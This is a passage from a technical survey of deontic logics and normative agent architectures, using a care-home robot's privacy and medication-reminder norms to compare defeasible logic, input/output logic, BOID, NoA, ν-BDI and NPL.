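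The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a similar story about a broken promise to show that rewriting the sentences doesn't help. If sentence 2 becomes h → O t, it follows from sentence 4 alone, because any "if h" statement is true in this logic when h is false. But the fact that Jones stays at home surely doesn't prove that he ought to tell his neighbours if he goes. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬h → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1, because Jones helps in every ideal world.

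One could also drop the principle that obligations never contradict each other, but in standard deontic logic a single pair of contradictory obligations then makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call deontic explosion. A robot that was both obliged and forbidden to file a report would also be obliged to perform every unrelated action, such as turning off the lights.

Even without that principle, the logic leads to what the encyclopedia calls a pragmatic oddity. It implies that someone who has broken a promise ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it. Likewise, it implies that the robot ought both to have disclosed nothing and to report the disclosure.

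*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) attributes the problem to the division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. Once the robot has told Ben about the tablets, every world it can still reach is non-ideal, whether or not it files a report. The logic needs more than two grades, so that a world with no disclosure ranks best, one with a disclosure and a report ranks next, and one with a disclosure and no report ranks worst. *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) had already called it obvious that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can still reach.

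José Carmo and Andrew Jones built a system on this idea. It separates what the agent ideally ought to do from what it actually ought to do, given what it can no longer change. The promise-breaker ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but actually ought to apologise. One objection, raised in the encyclopedia, is that it's unclear which of the two should guide action, since nobody can follow both. Logicians are still working on the system. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen reported a conflict between some of its conditions in 2017, Carmo and Jones revised the system in 2022, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites both papers.

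A robot must also handle exceptions to norms and reach answers quickly. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, observe that most deontic logics offer neither a way to override a norm nor an efficient program for reasoning. Defeasible deontic logic is the only exception they name.

### Rules that give way

Donald Nute, an American philosopher, introduced defeasible logic in 1987. A theory in this logic has five parts, which Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* illustrates mostly with examples about birds.

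| Ingredient | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | holds beyond dispute | Tweety is an emu |
| Strict rule | gives a conclusion beyond dispute if its conditions are beyond dispute | emus are birds |
| Defeasible rule | gives a conclusion unless contrary evidence blocks it | birds typically fly |
| Defeater | can block a conclusion but never establish one | a heavy animal might not fly |
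| Superiority relation | ranks one rule above an opposing rule | the rule that birds with broken wings don't fly beats the rule that birds fly |

The superiority relation can't run in a circle, and it matters only between rules with opposite conclusions.

N1 and N3 can be written as four rules:

- *Duty* (strict): if the reader picks up Carla's badge and the roster lists her for this shift, the nurse on duty is present.
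- *Privacy* (defeasible, N1): if somebody besides Anna is present, the robot must not discuss her medication.
- *Nurse* (defeater, N3): if the nurse on duty is present, the ban on discussing medication may not hold.
- *Outsider* (defeasible): if somebody other than Anna and the nurse on duty is present, the robot must not discuss her medication.

*Outsider* is superior to *Nurse* because N3 covers only the nurse. *Nurse* is a defeater because N3 permits the robot to speak but does not require it to. An ordinary defeasible rule with the opposite conclusion could oblige the robot to talk about tablets whenever Carla walked in.

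If facts and strict rules alone establish a conclusion, the program accepts it. Otherwise the conclusion has to pass three tests:

1. Facts and strict rules don't establish the opposite.
2. At least one strict or defeasible rule supports the conclusion, and the program has proved all of that rule's conditions.
3. For every rule on the other side, including defeaters, the program has either shown that one of its conditions can't be proved or found a stronger rule for the conclusion whose conditions it has proved.

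Suppose the fact base contains only "somebody besides Anna is present" and "the roster lists Carla for this shift". The program checks whether the robot must stay silent about the medication. Nothing establishes the opposite, so the conclusion passes test 1. The condition of *Privacy* is met, so it also passes test 2. The only opposing rule, *Nurse*, requires the nurse on duty to be present. *Duty* could establish that, but it needs a badge reading, which is missing. *Nurse* therefore doesn't apply, the conclusion passes test 3, and the robot must stay silent.

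Now the badge reader detects Carla's badge. With this fact, *Duty* establishes that the nurse on duty is present, so *Nurse* applies. Test 3 now requires a rule in favour of silence that is stronger than *Nurse*. *Privacy* isn't stronger, and *Outsider* has no support, so the robot no longer has to stay silent, even though it deleted nothing from its fact base.

Then Ben walks in, and the robot adds "somebody other than Anna and the nurse on duty is present". *Nurse* still applies, but *Outsider* now applies too and is superior to it. The conclusion passes test 3 again, and the robot must stop talking about the tablets.

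The rule that answers an attack doesn't have to be the rule that first supported the conclusion. In the last step, *Privacy* could satisfy test 2 while *Outsider* answered the attack from *Nurse*. Maher describes such rules as working in teams. In his example, two rules say that a platypus is a mammal, because it is a monotreme and has fur, and two say that it isn't, because it lays eggs and has a bill. No rule beats both of its opponents, but the monotreme rule beats the egg rule and the fur rule beats the bill rule, so together they establish that a platypus is a mammal.

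If neither of two opposing rules is superior, the logic gives neither conclusion. Suppose N2 becomes a defeasible rule that the robot must speak, and at 08:14 Ben is still in his chair. N1 and N2 then block each other, so the program reports neither an obligation to speak nor one to stay silent. This is a cautious way to treat conflicting evidence about birds, but it is risky for a robot because the program gives the same result when two serious duties conflict as when no norm applies. The designer has to check for such conflicts separately.

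Circular rules can leave the program without an answer. Suppose one rule makes Carla the nurse on duty if Dora is her deputy, and another makes Dora her deputy if Carla is the nurse on duty. Without other evidence, neither claim is supported, but the logic doesn't detect loops, so it can't prove that Carla is on duty or that this is unprovable. *Nurse* then stays undecided, and so does *Privacy*. If the robot speaks whenever it hasn't proved a ban, it will speak here, just as it would with permission.

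### From defeasible rules to defeasible duties

In plain defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion is a statement about the world. If N1's conclusion, "the robot doesn't discuss medication", were read this way, the program could infer from N1 that the robot hadn't discussed medication, and a breach would look like a mistaken observation. A deontic version therefore has to mark which rules give obligations or permissions.

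*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) extends the logic to three concepts of permission, including explicit permissions that act as exceptions to prohibitions, as N3 does. The system also has an operator for contrary-to-duty obligations, which orders duties so that the next one takes effect if the agent violates the one before, as in "disclose nothing; failing that, report the disclosure". Another operator orders strong permissions in a similar way.

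Such a chain doesn't quite capture N4, because N4 can apply without a violation. N4 works better as a separate rule whose condition is that Ben heard.

The main attraction of defeasible logic is speed. In 2001 Maher proved that a program can compute every conclusion of a propositional theory in time proportional to the theory's size. The program first rewrites the theory to remove defeaters and superiority, which lengthens it by no more than a constant factor. Then, when it proves a statement, it deletes that statement from the conditions of every rule, and when it shows that a statement can't be proved, it deletes every rule that requires it. It never has to backtrack. Governatori and colleagues report that their deontic version also runs in linear time.

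By comparison, cautious reasoning in default logic, an older system for rules with exceptions, is at least as hard as the Π₂ᵖ problems that Eiter and Gottlob found in belief revision. Defeasible logic gets much of its speed from requiring each condition and conclusion in its rules to be a plain statement or its negation, a restriction it shares with the fast revision method of Alechina, Jago and Logan.

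"Propositional" also means that the rules contain no variables. A norm about any resident, any other person and any room must be expanded into a separate rule for each combination before the linear-time computation begins. In a home with 40 residents, 100 other people and 40 rooms, that one norm becomes 160,000 rules. Linear time is still fast at that size, but each extra variable multiplies the number of rules again. For a related logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) gives linear time for propositional theories but exponential time for arbitrary ones.

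The linear result also assumes that the superiority relation is already given. In *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) studied the reverse task of changing a conclusion by changing only which rules beat which. They proved that this is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. If a robot refuses to talk to nurses, its manager can quickly check whether a proposed ranking of the rules fixes the problem, but finding such a ranking may take far longer.

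### When a violation looks like an exception

Many systems rank the more specific rule above the more general one. "Eat asparagus with your fingers" overrides "don't eat with your fingers" because its condition is narrower. For N3, the same principle correctly ranks the nurse exception above the general ban.

But suppose the care home adds a norm that if the robot does discuss medication in front of a visitor, it must whisper. In James Forrester's 1984 puzzle, which has the same structure, Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should kill him gently. Whispering about medication is still talking about it, so the new norm contradicts N1, and its condition is narrower than N1's. A program that always applies the more specific of two conflicting rules will therefore treat whispering to Ben as an approved exception and record no violation.

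*An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) warns that preferring specific rules, which works well for reasoning about facts, can interfere with the possibility of violating norms. A penguin that can't fly doesn't violate the rule that birds fly, but a whispered disclosure does violate N1.

Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot published a standard test case in 1996. A holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it does, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside norm is an exception, so an owner by the sea who puts up a fence does nothing wrong. The white-fence norm is contrary-to-duty, meaning that it applies when the ban on fences has been violated. An inland owner who paints the fence white follows this norm but still violates the ban, and should take the fence down.

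Hatschka and colleagues therefore encode the two kinds of norm differently in answer set programming, where a solver looks for sets of statements that fit the program's rules. Some of the rules are weak constraints, which a set may break for a penalty, and the solver picks the sets with the lowest total penalty. For a norm with an exception, the penalty for ignoring the obligation applies only if the exception is absent. For a contrary-to-duty norm, the penalty applies to any set in which the agent fails in its original duty but has no duty to make amends. The solver correctly finds that a fence by the sea doesn't have to be white.

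The method still requires a person to identify which norms are exceptions and which are contrary-to-duty, by sorting every norm into one of six kinds before encoding it.

### Norms as pairs

Makinson and van der Torre developed a different approach in papers from 2000 and 2001, and summarised it in *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2003). They start by observing that norms are neither true nor false. An agent can obey or break the norm "remind Anna", and people can criticise it as a bad rule, but calling it true makes no sense. Standard deontic logic nonetheless joins norms with "and" and "not" as if they were ordinary statements.

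In input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), where a is the condition and x is what the norm requires. N2 becomes (a dose is due, the robot reminds the resident). If a norm has no condition, its first element is ⊤, a symbol for something that is always true. A set of such pairs, G, takes facts as input and produces obligations as output.

The simplest version is:

out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

Here A is the set of facts, and Cn means "everything that follows logically from". The formula works from the inside outwards:

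1. Cn(A): work out everything that follows from the facts.
2. G(Cn(A)): for each norm whose condition is now on the list, collect what it requires.
3. Cn again: work out everything that follows from those requirements.

Suppose A contains "Carla is present" and "if Carla is present, somebody besides Anna is present". These imply that somebody besides Anna is present, so N1's pair outputs "the robot doesn't discuss medication". The facts themselves are not outputs, so Carla is not obliged to be present.

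Out₁ has two gaps. The first is that it can't reason by cases. If one norm requires silence for visitors and another requires it for cleaners, and the robot knows only that the other person is a visitor or a cleaner, neither condition follows from the facts, so out₁ derives no obligation. Out₂ considers each case and derives the obligation to be silent. The second gap is that out₁ doesn't use one derived obligation to derive another. If the robot must remind Anna, and must face her whenever it reminds her, out₁ doesn't derive the duty to face her until the reminder is a fact. Out₃ derives it from the duty to remind her, and out₄ combines the abilities of out₂ and out₃.

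Reusing obligations as inputs is a form of deontic detachment, so it brings back Chisholm's problem. Parent and van der Torre (2015), in *Constrained I/O logics*, write Jones's norms as (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t). Given the fact ¬h, both out₃ and out₄ require Jones to tell his neighbours and not to tell them, and everything else follows from that contradiction.

### The cottage with a dog

Even out₁ fails on a simpler case. Makinson and van der Torre adapt the cottage so that it has two norms. I will call them the ban and the dog rule:

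- The ban, (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)): the cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog.
- The dog rule, (d, f ∧ w): if there is a dog, there must be a fence and a warning sign.

The cottage has a dog. The ban's condition is always true, so the ban outputs "no fence and no dog". The dog rule outputs "a fence and a warning sign". The combined output therefore requires both a fence and no fence. It also requires that there be no dog, which doesn't tell an owner who can't get rid of the dog what to do.

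One could stop a norm from applying in any situation more specific than its condition. The ban would then no longer apply to cottages with dogs, or to cottages with red doors. Makinson and van der Torre call this very heavy-handed.

"Constraints for Input/Output Logics" adapts AGM contraction to remove norms rather than beliefs. The method finds the maximal sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts, meaning that putting back any other norm would make the output inconsistent with them. These sets form the maxfamily, and their outputs form the outfamily.

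| Norms kept | Output when there is a dog | Consistent with the dog? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| both | no dog, no fence, a fence, a sign | no |
| only the ban | no dog, no fence | no |
| only the dog rule | a fence and a sign | yes |
| neither | nothing | yes, but the dog rule could go back in |

Only the set with the dog rule qualifies, so the owner must put up a fence and a sign. The program also gives the correct result for Jones's case. It drops (⊤, h), keeps the other two norms, and derives that he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

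The method also handles cases where someone violates a duty that arose from an earlier violation. Parent and van der Torre give the norms "keep your promise", "if you don't, apologise" and "if you do neither, be ashamed". Someone who has broken a promise must apologise. If they have also failed to apologise, they must be ashamed, and the logic no longer derives the duty to apologise.

The same technique handles conflicts in which nobody has done anything wrong. At 08:14, with Ben in his chair, the program can keep N1 or N2 but not both, so the maxfamily has two members. A sceptical agent accepts only what all the outputs share, while a credulous agent combines them. Here the credulous agent gets a contradiction, and the sceptical agent gets neither duty, as in defeasible logic. The sceptical approach is more useful when two residents in different wings are due a reminder and the robot can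 reach only one, because its output then includes a duty to remind at least one of them.

### What the repair loses

One of the doubts Makinson and van der Torre list about their own method is that the answer depends on how people write the norms. Suppose the cottage's ban is split into two norms, "no fence" and "no dog", which together mean the same as the original. When there is a dog, the program has to drop "no dog", but it can now keep either "no fence" or the dog rule, so the maxfamily has two members instead of one. A sceptical owner no longer has to put up a fence and a sign, and must have a sign only if the cottage has a fence.

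The method may also remove too much. If the ban in its original form is the only norm and an owner has a dog, the method drops the whole ban, including the part about fences. Suppose a care home tells its robot, in a single norm, not to reveal Anna's medication or her diagnosis. If the robot accidentally names one of her tablets, the program drops the whole norm, and nothing in its output forbids the robot from telling Ben her diagnosis.

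Splitting each norm into its smallest parts would keep the diagnosis secret. But Makinson and van der Torre aren't sure it suits every norm of this shape, and they say it "looks suspiciously like hacking". In the cottage example with both norms, splitting also removed the duty to put up a fence and a sign.

It's also unclear when the program should cut at all. Suppose the dog rule requires only a warning sign. The owner's duties are then to have no fence, no dog and a sign. These are consistent with one another but not with the fact that there is a dog. Telling the owner to have no dog is useless if the dog can't be removed, but it is the right instruction if the owner could give the dog away.

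Parent and van der Torre make a stronger demand, which they call violation detection. A norm should still apply when it is broken, just as a speeding driver still has to obey the speed limit. Constrained output doesn't meet this demand, because it removes N1 once "the robot discusses medication in front of Ben" is a fact. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) has the same drawback, because it deals with Chisholm's case in a similar way, by accepting only obligations consistent with the facts.

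This matters when the robot is in the middle of a sentence. It has told Ben the name of one tablet and is about to name another. N4 requires it to file a report, but the output no longer includes N1, which should make it stop talking.

Using separate statements for separate moments would solve this. Parent and van der Torre use them for a light that is on now and must be off next. The robot can't change what it said at 08:02, but it can still choose what to say at 08:03. If N1 produces a separate prohibition for each moment, the program drops only the one for 08:02. This is again a form of splitting, but here there is an independent reason for it.

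### What a permission permits

Input/output logic also formalizes von Wright's distinction between weak and strong permission. Weak permission becomes negative permission, under which an act x is permitted in situation a if (a, ¬x) isn't in the output. Strong permission becomes positive permission, which extends to whatever follows from what the code expressly allows, though it is difficult to define what follows.

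Makinson and van der Torre offer two answers. Under forward permission, the program temporarily treats one express permission as an obligation, adds it to the real obligations, and derives what follows. It may add only one permission at a time, because permissions don't combine as obligations do. A robot that may recharge at noon and may escort a visitor at noon doesn't therefore have permission to do both at once.

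Backward permission protects an act from future bans. Suppose the robot must have the medication chart open whenever it discusses medication, and N3 lets it discuss medication with Carla. If a manager banned it from opening the chart in front of Carla, it could no longer have the discussion that N3 allows. The ban would be incoherent with the existing code, so the robot has backward permission to open the chart in front of Carla. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that forward permission suits citizens, who want to know what they may do, and backward permission suits legislators, who need to know what they can still forbid.

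A negative permission can disappear when the robot learns more, because the new facts may trigger a prohibition. A forward permission, however, carries over to every more specific situation. If N3's condition is only "the nurse on duty is present", it also permits the robot to speak when the nurse and Ben are both there. To exclude that case, the condition has to require that she is the only other person in the room.

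Forward permission also doesn't defeat other norms. With Carla alone in the room, N3 permits the discussion, but N1 still forbids it because Carla is somebody besides Anna. To make N3 an exception to N1, the designer has to write it into N1's condition or add a priority. Defeasible logic, by contrast, has exceptions built in but needs an extra operator for contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Listing an agent's duties with a SAT solver

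For two decades, few programs could reason with input/output logic. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, translates it into formulas built with "and", "or" and "not". Fast programs called SAT solvers already exist to look for a way to make such formulas true.

To find out whether a norm is triggered, the program uses the solver to check whether all the facts could be true while the norm's condition is false. If that's impossible, the condition follows from the facts, so the norm is triggered. Out₁ requires one check per norm, so the robot's four norms require four checks.

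Most earlier programs could only check whether a given obligation held. Steen's program rio also produces a short list from which all the current obligations follow. This helps an agent entering a new situation, which would otherwise have to guess what its duties might be and could miss an important one. The agent can then check each action it is considering against the list.

The number of questions depends on the version of the logic. For out₃, it may grow with the square of the number of norms, because each new obligation can trigger others. For out₂, it may grow exponentially. For constrained output, which deals with violations, rio starts with the full set of norms and removes one at a time until the rest are consistent with the facts. In the worst case, it has to test every subset. The robot's four norms have 16 subsets, and each added norm doubles that number. Steen notes that better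 search techniques would help in practice but wouldn't change the worst case.

Steen tried rio on Chisholm's example, where it gave the expected answer, and on a real dispute between courts. In May 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on a bond-buying programme because it considered the ruling methodologically unsound. Steen wrote the case as seven statements of fact and nine norms. Some of the norms expressed the German court's view and some the European court's.

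The norms produced a contradiction until constraints were added, after which rio found three maximal sets of norms. One set matched the European court's view and the other two matched the German court's. All three implied that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodologically sound, but none determined whether it was sound. When Steen ranked one court's norms above the other's, rio's result matched the view of the court whose norms ranked higher.

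These examples are small, and Steen leaves extensive testing to future work. He knows of no other program that lists obligations in this way, and only a few small benchmarks exist.

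## Building norms into agents: triggers, deadlines and institutional facts, from 1999

A program such as rio takes a set of facts and lists the obligations that follow from them. If the robot reminds Anna at 08:02 and adds this to its facts, the simplest input/output logic still lists the duty to remind her, because her dose is still due. A running agent needs to remember which obligations it has already met and when the others run out. It also needs a way to choose a course of action, because a list of duties doesn't determine which one to take.

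### Agents that can break a norm on purpose

In 1999 Cristiano Castelfranchi, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur proposed deliberative normative agents, which store norms as explicit statements that they can reason about, exchange with other agents and adopt. The simplest way to make an agent obey a norm is to remove the forbidden action from its program, but these agents keep the action available and can choose to violate a norm in a specific context. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives this as their distinguishing ability.

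The four researchers argued that intelligent violation can be useful. Suppose Anna collapses while Ben is visiting. Ben calls an ambulance, and the dispatcher asks whether she takes blood thinners, so Ben asks the robot. N1 forbids it to answer, and nobody thought to write an exception for emergencies. If the designer has built N1 in as a hard limit, the robot can't help.

In a deliberative normative agent, a norm works as a goal about the agent's own reasoning. It can affect which goals the agent generates and selects, and which plans it makes and picks. N2 gives the robot a new goal, reminding Anna, while N1 mostly affects which plan it picks.

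An agent that can break N1 needs some way to judge whether its reason is good enough. In 2012 Natasha Alechina, Dastani and Logan described agents that compare goals, norms and sanctions, and may accept a sanction if the violation is worth it overall. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* assigns values to these for an agent that helps after an earthquake. Setting up a survivors' camp is worth 18 units, and building a shelter too soon after a shock carries a penalty of 5. If the agent could set up the camp only by building too soon, it would still gain 13 units overall. The designer chooses both numbers, so the agent's judgement about when to break a norm depends on how well the designer chose them.

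### BOID and the order of attitudes

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, in *The BOID Architecture* (2001), settle such choices by a fixed order. A BOID agent has four components, for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and each can be written as a set of if-then rules. In outline, the agent reasons like this:

1. Start with the observed facts.
2. Find the rules whose conditions are in the set and whose conclusions don't contradict it.
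3. Apply a rule from the highest-ranked component and add its conclusion to the set.
4. Go back to step 2 until nothing new appears.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts explain in *BOID* (2022) that the result contains goals, which a standard planner can turn into actions. Each conclusion becomes a new input, so the agent can consider an action's effects before committing to it.

Suppose the robot has a desire rule to answer residents' questions, and Anna asks in front of Ben whether she has had her tablets. If obligations rank above desires, N1 puts "don't discuss medication" into the set first, which blocks the answer. If desires rank higher, the robot answers. Researchers call the first kind of agent social and the second selfish. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) defines agent types by how they resolve these conflicts.

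If intentions rank above obligations, a robot that has started its reminder will finish the sentence even if Ben walks in halfway through. If desires rank above beliefs, a robot can conclude that Ben has left because it wants privacy. Sensible designs therefore put beliefs first, which leaves six of the 24 possible orders.

A fixed order brings back the problem of the collapsed resident, though. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, point out that BOID's socially responsible agents always choose actions that fulfil their obligations. Ordering the components also doesn't resolve a conflict between N1 and N2, because both are obligations in BOID and belong to the same component, so the designer has to rank individual rules as well.

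BOID has seen little practical use. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues attribute this to a lack of robust implementations, the amount of computation needed to reason in richer languages, and the difficulty of predicting how large sets of rules will interact.

### Putting the norms on the plans

BDI agents usually choose from a library of ready-made plans. Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman's Normative Agent Architecture (NoA), from 2003, applies norms to these plans. Suppose the robot has two plans for N2. It can speak at once, or it can ask any visitor to step outside and then speak. With Ben in the room, N1 rules out the first plan.

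According to Yan and colleagues, NoA at first filtered out actions that violated an adopted norm, and an extended version labelled them instead. If Ben refuses to leave, the robot has no plan left after filtering, but with labelling it still has a plan, marked as breaking N1. Meneguzzi and colleagues call NoA a useful and novel exercise but note that its inventors described it informally and reported no tests.

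Their own architecture, ν-BDI, evaluates each way of filling in a plan's details separately. In their example, area 1 is flooding, and the plan is to isolate it, evacuate its people to another area, and deploy emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and another requires the services to come from areas 2 to 4. The agent tries out each version of the plan on a copy of its beliefs, adding a point for each norm the plan would fulfil and subtracting one for each violation.

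| Evacuate to | Deploy from | Evacuation norm | Deployment norm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| area 2 | area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

Area 2 becomes unsafe only after the agent starts planning, because the plan's first step isolates area 1. An agent that checked only the norms triggered at the start would miss this, so the trial run is needed to detect it.

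A plan's score is its ordinary usefulness plus a weight for each fulfilment minus a weight for each violation. The same two weights cover every norm, so missing a medication reminder lowers the score only as much as missing a cleaning round. The trial run also leaves out the passage of time. Assume that the two weights are equal and that speaking and waiting are equally useful. If the robot speaks in front of Ben, it fulfils N2 and violates N1, so the norms add 0 to the score. If it waits, they also add 0, because no event in the trial run makes 08:15 arrive. The two plans therefore score the same.

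### The life of one obligation

Each dose creates a copy of N2, which I will call an instance. At 08:00, Anna's dose triggers an instance that requires the robot to remind her about that dose by 08:15. The instance is pending until the robot fulfils it or the deadline passes. An instance expires when the agent no longer has to consider it, and the agent should keep a record of whether it was fulfilled or violated.

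Each norm in ν-BDI has a triggering condition and an expiry condition. In NPL, a normative programming language used with the agent platform JaCaMo, each obligation has a goal, a deadline and a condition that must stay true for the obligation to remain in force. If N2 expires after 15 minutes in ν-BDI, and in NPL it stays in force only while the dose is still due, the two systems treat the instance as follows.

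| What happens after 08:00 | ν-BDI | NPL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the robot reminds Anna at 08:02 | fulfilled at 08:02, expires at 08:15 | fulfilled at 08:02 |
| the robot gives no reminder | violated at 08:15 | unfulfilled at 08:15 |
| a doctor cancels the dose at 08:06, before any reminder | still pending at 08:06, violated at 08:15 | inactive at 08:06 |

In the last case, ν-BDI records a violation even though the robot did what it should have. Ending the instance on cancellation wouldn't help, because ν-BDI treats every obligation that expires unfulfilled as violated, so the false violation would appear at 08:06. NPL avoids this with a separate state for obligations that lapse.

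An earlier version of ν-BDI is inconsistent on this point. *Nu-BDI* (Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2012) defines an instance as being in effect only while its triggering condition holds, so N2 would lapse when the doctor cancels the dose. But the paper's algorithm deletes an instance only when its expiry condition holds, which would leave the obligation in the agent's records.

The reason for the withdrawal also matters. If the doctor cancels the dose at 08:06, the robot had an obligation for six minutes. This is an update, and "inactive" fits it well. If a carer finds at 08:06 that the 08:00 entry belonged to another resident, Anna's dose was never due and N2 never bound the robot to remind her. This is a revision, so the robot should correct the history, for example in an event calculus record, and create a late instance for the other resident.

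Ν-BDI keeps a fulfilled instance until it expires and doesn't create a duplicate. If it deleted the instance on fulfilment, the robot would trigger N2 again on its next pass and keep reminding Anna, because the dose is still due at 08:03. After 08:15, ν-BDI doesn't create a new instance either, because it never triggers a norm whose expiry condition already holds.

Once ν-BDI has marked an obligation as fulfilled, nothing later can change that. This saves work, but it's risky because ν-BDI also assumes that actions always succeed. If the robot's loudspeaker is broken at 08:02, the agent still adds the expected effect of speaking to its beliefs, marks N2 as fulfilled, and has no reason to try again.

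Whether a norm requires an action or a state can also change the result. Suppose the robot reminds Anna at 07:59, a minute early. If N2 requires the action of reminding her, the reminder doesn't count, since the obligation didn't exist yet. If N2 requires the state of Anna having been reminded, ν-BDI finds that state in the fact base after 08:00 and marks the obligation as fulfilled. Meneguzzi and colleagues keep both kinds of norm because the law does. For example, being under the influence of an opiate is an offence if the person took heroin, but not if they took morphine prescribed by a doctor.

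### Doing something once and keeping something up

N2 is an achievement obligation, so one reminder before the deadline is enough. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true for a whole period. For example, the care home might require Anna's call button to be within her reach whenever she is in bed. If the robot moves the button away at 10:00 and puts it back at 10:05, it has violated the norm. A program that treated this as an achievement obligation would mark it fulfilled the first time the button was within reach and stop checking.

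When the agent learns whether it has complied also depends on the type of obligation. With an achievement obligation, it knows it has succeeded as soon as it acts, but knows it has failed only at the deadline. With a maintenance obligation or a prohibition such as N1, it learns of a failure immediately but can confirm success only at the end of the period.

Ν-BDI handles only achievement obligations. A designer can work around this by forbidding the opposite state, so that the robot must not let the button be out of reach. But the algorithm checks such a prohibition only against newly added beliefs, so it wouldn't detect a violation if the button was already out of reach when Anna went to bed.

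In NPL, the term "maintenance condition" is somewhat confusing because it means the condition that keeps an obligation in force. For N2, this condition is that the dose is still due, but the robot doesn't have to keep it due.

### Who counts as the nurse on duty

The philosopher John Searle expressed the rules behind institutional facts in the form "X counts as Y in context C". Mohajeri Parizi (2024), in *An Agent-based Approach to the Governance of Complex Cyber-Infrastructures*, gives the example of an auction, where raising a hand counts as a bid. In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a logic of such rules that ties each rule to a particular institution. They used it to analyse institutional power, the ability to create an institutional fact by performing some act.

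Having the power to do something is different from having permission to do it. If only the ward manager can assign shifts, a receptionist who types a name into the roster hasn't put anyone on duty, even if nobody forbade her to type it. If the manager assigns a nurse to a third night in a row, the nurse is on duty even though the assignment may break the home's policy.

The robot reaches "the nurse on duty is present" in three steps:

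1. The reader picks up a badge that the home issued to Carla, so Carla is probably in the room. This is ordinary evidence about the physical world.
2. The ward manager entered Carla on the roster for the shift from 07:00 to 15:00. In this home, such an entry counts as assigning her to the shift.
3. It is 08:00. A nurse assigned to the current shift counts as being on duty.

An error in any of these can change which norms the robot thinks are triggered.

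| Error | What the robot derives | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ben has picked up Carla's badge, and the robot takes him for her | the nurse on duty is present | discusses the tablets in front of Ben under N3, and files no report |
| the robot accepts the receptionist's entry for Dora, who is visiting on her day off | Dora is on duty | discusses the tablets in front of Dora, and files no report |
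| Carla stays to chat after 15:00, and the robot doesn't recheck the shift | Carla is still on duty | goes on discussing the tablets under N3 |

Ben's borrowed badge gives the robot a false belief, which makes it apply N3 and prevents N4 from being triggered. Better logic in the later steps wouldn't catch either failure. An agent could attach a degree of certainty to the badge reading, an approach Criado, Argente and colleagues discuss in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*.

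The third error has a different cause. At 15:00 an institutional fact ends and N3 no longer permits the discussion, but no sensor reading changes. Carla is still in the same chair with the same badge. The robot must therefore redo this step at certain times as well as when it observes something new.

Keeping the counts-as rules separate from the norms makes both easier to change. Mohajeri Parizi notes that cash from a customer and a notice of a bank transfer can both count as payment. The rules of a sale then need to mention only payment. Similarly, if the care home replaces its badges with fingerprint readers, only the first of the three steps changes, and N3 stays the same. NPL supports this separation because its programs contain inference rules as well as norms.

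### Checking only what has changed

ν-BDI goes through every norm and every existing instance after each change to its beliefs and after each step of each plan it tries out. In the flood example, six versions of a three-step plan require 18 such passes before the agent does anything.

Meneguzzi and colleagues say the computational overhead is very low, and they tested the system on an evacuation scenario. But they give no running times and leave a detailed complexity analysis to future work. For comparison, they cite an agent framework by Governatori and Rotolo that is built on defeasible logic and, like that logic, runs in linear time and has no variables.

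Rule engines have long had methods to avoid rechecking every condition when a fact changes. The best known is Rete, which the computer scientist Charles Forgy published in 1982. It stores partial matches between facts and conditions, much as Doyle's system stored reasons for beliefs.

Suppose N1's condition has two parts: a resident is in a room, and a visitor or staff member is in the same room. The engine keeps a list of matches for each part and a third list of the pairs that satisfy both. When Ben enters room 12, the engine adds him to the second list, looks for residents in room 12, finds Anna, and adds the pair to the third list. The new pair triggers N1. The engine doesn't check N2, because N2's condition doesn't involve Ben's arrival.

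In a home with 40 residents and 100 other people, checking N1 from scratch can require comparing 4,000 pairs. With the stored lists, the engine compares Ben with at most 40 residents, or only with Anna if it indexes the lists by room. When Ben leaves, the engine deletes the matches that depended on him, and N1 is no longer triggered in Anna's room.

N3 is harder because it requires that nobody except the nurse is present with the resident. The engine can handle this by counting the people who would block the exception. The exception applies when the nurse is there and the count is zero. Ben's arrival raises the count to one.

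The stored matches take up memory, and badly written conditions can produce very many of them. The method also saves little if every norm includes a fact that changes constantly, such as the current time. A better design puts upcoming times in a queue, earliest first, and checks only the front of it. At 08:00 the robot's queue would hold 08:15 for N2 and 15:00 for the end of Carla's shift, and the robot could ignore each until it arrived.

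### Inside the agent or outside it

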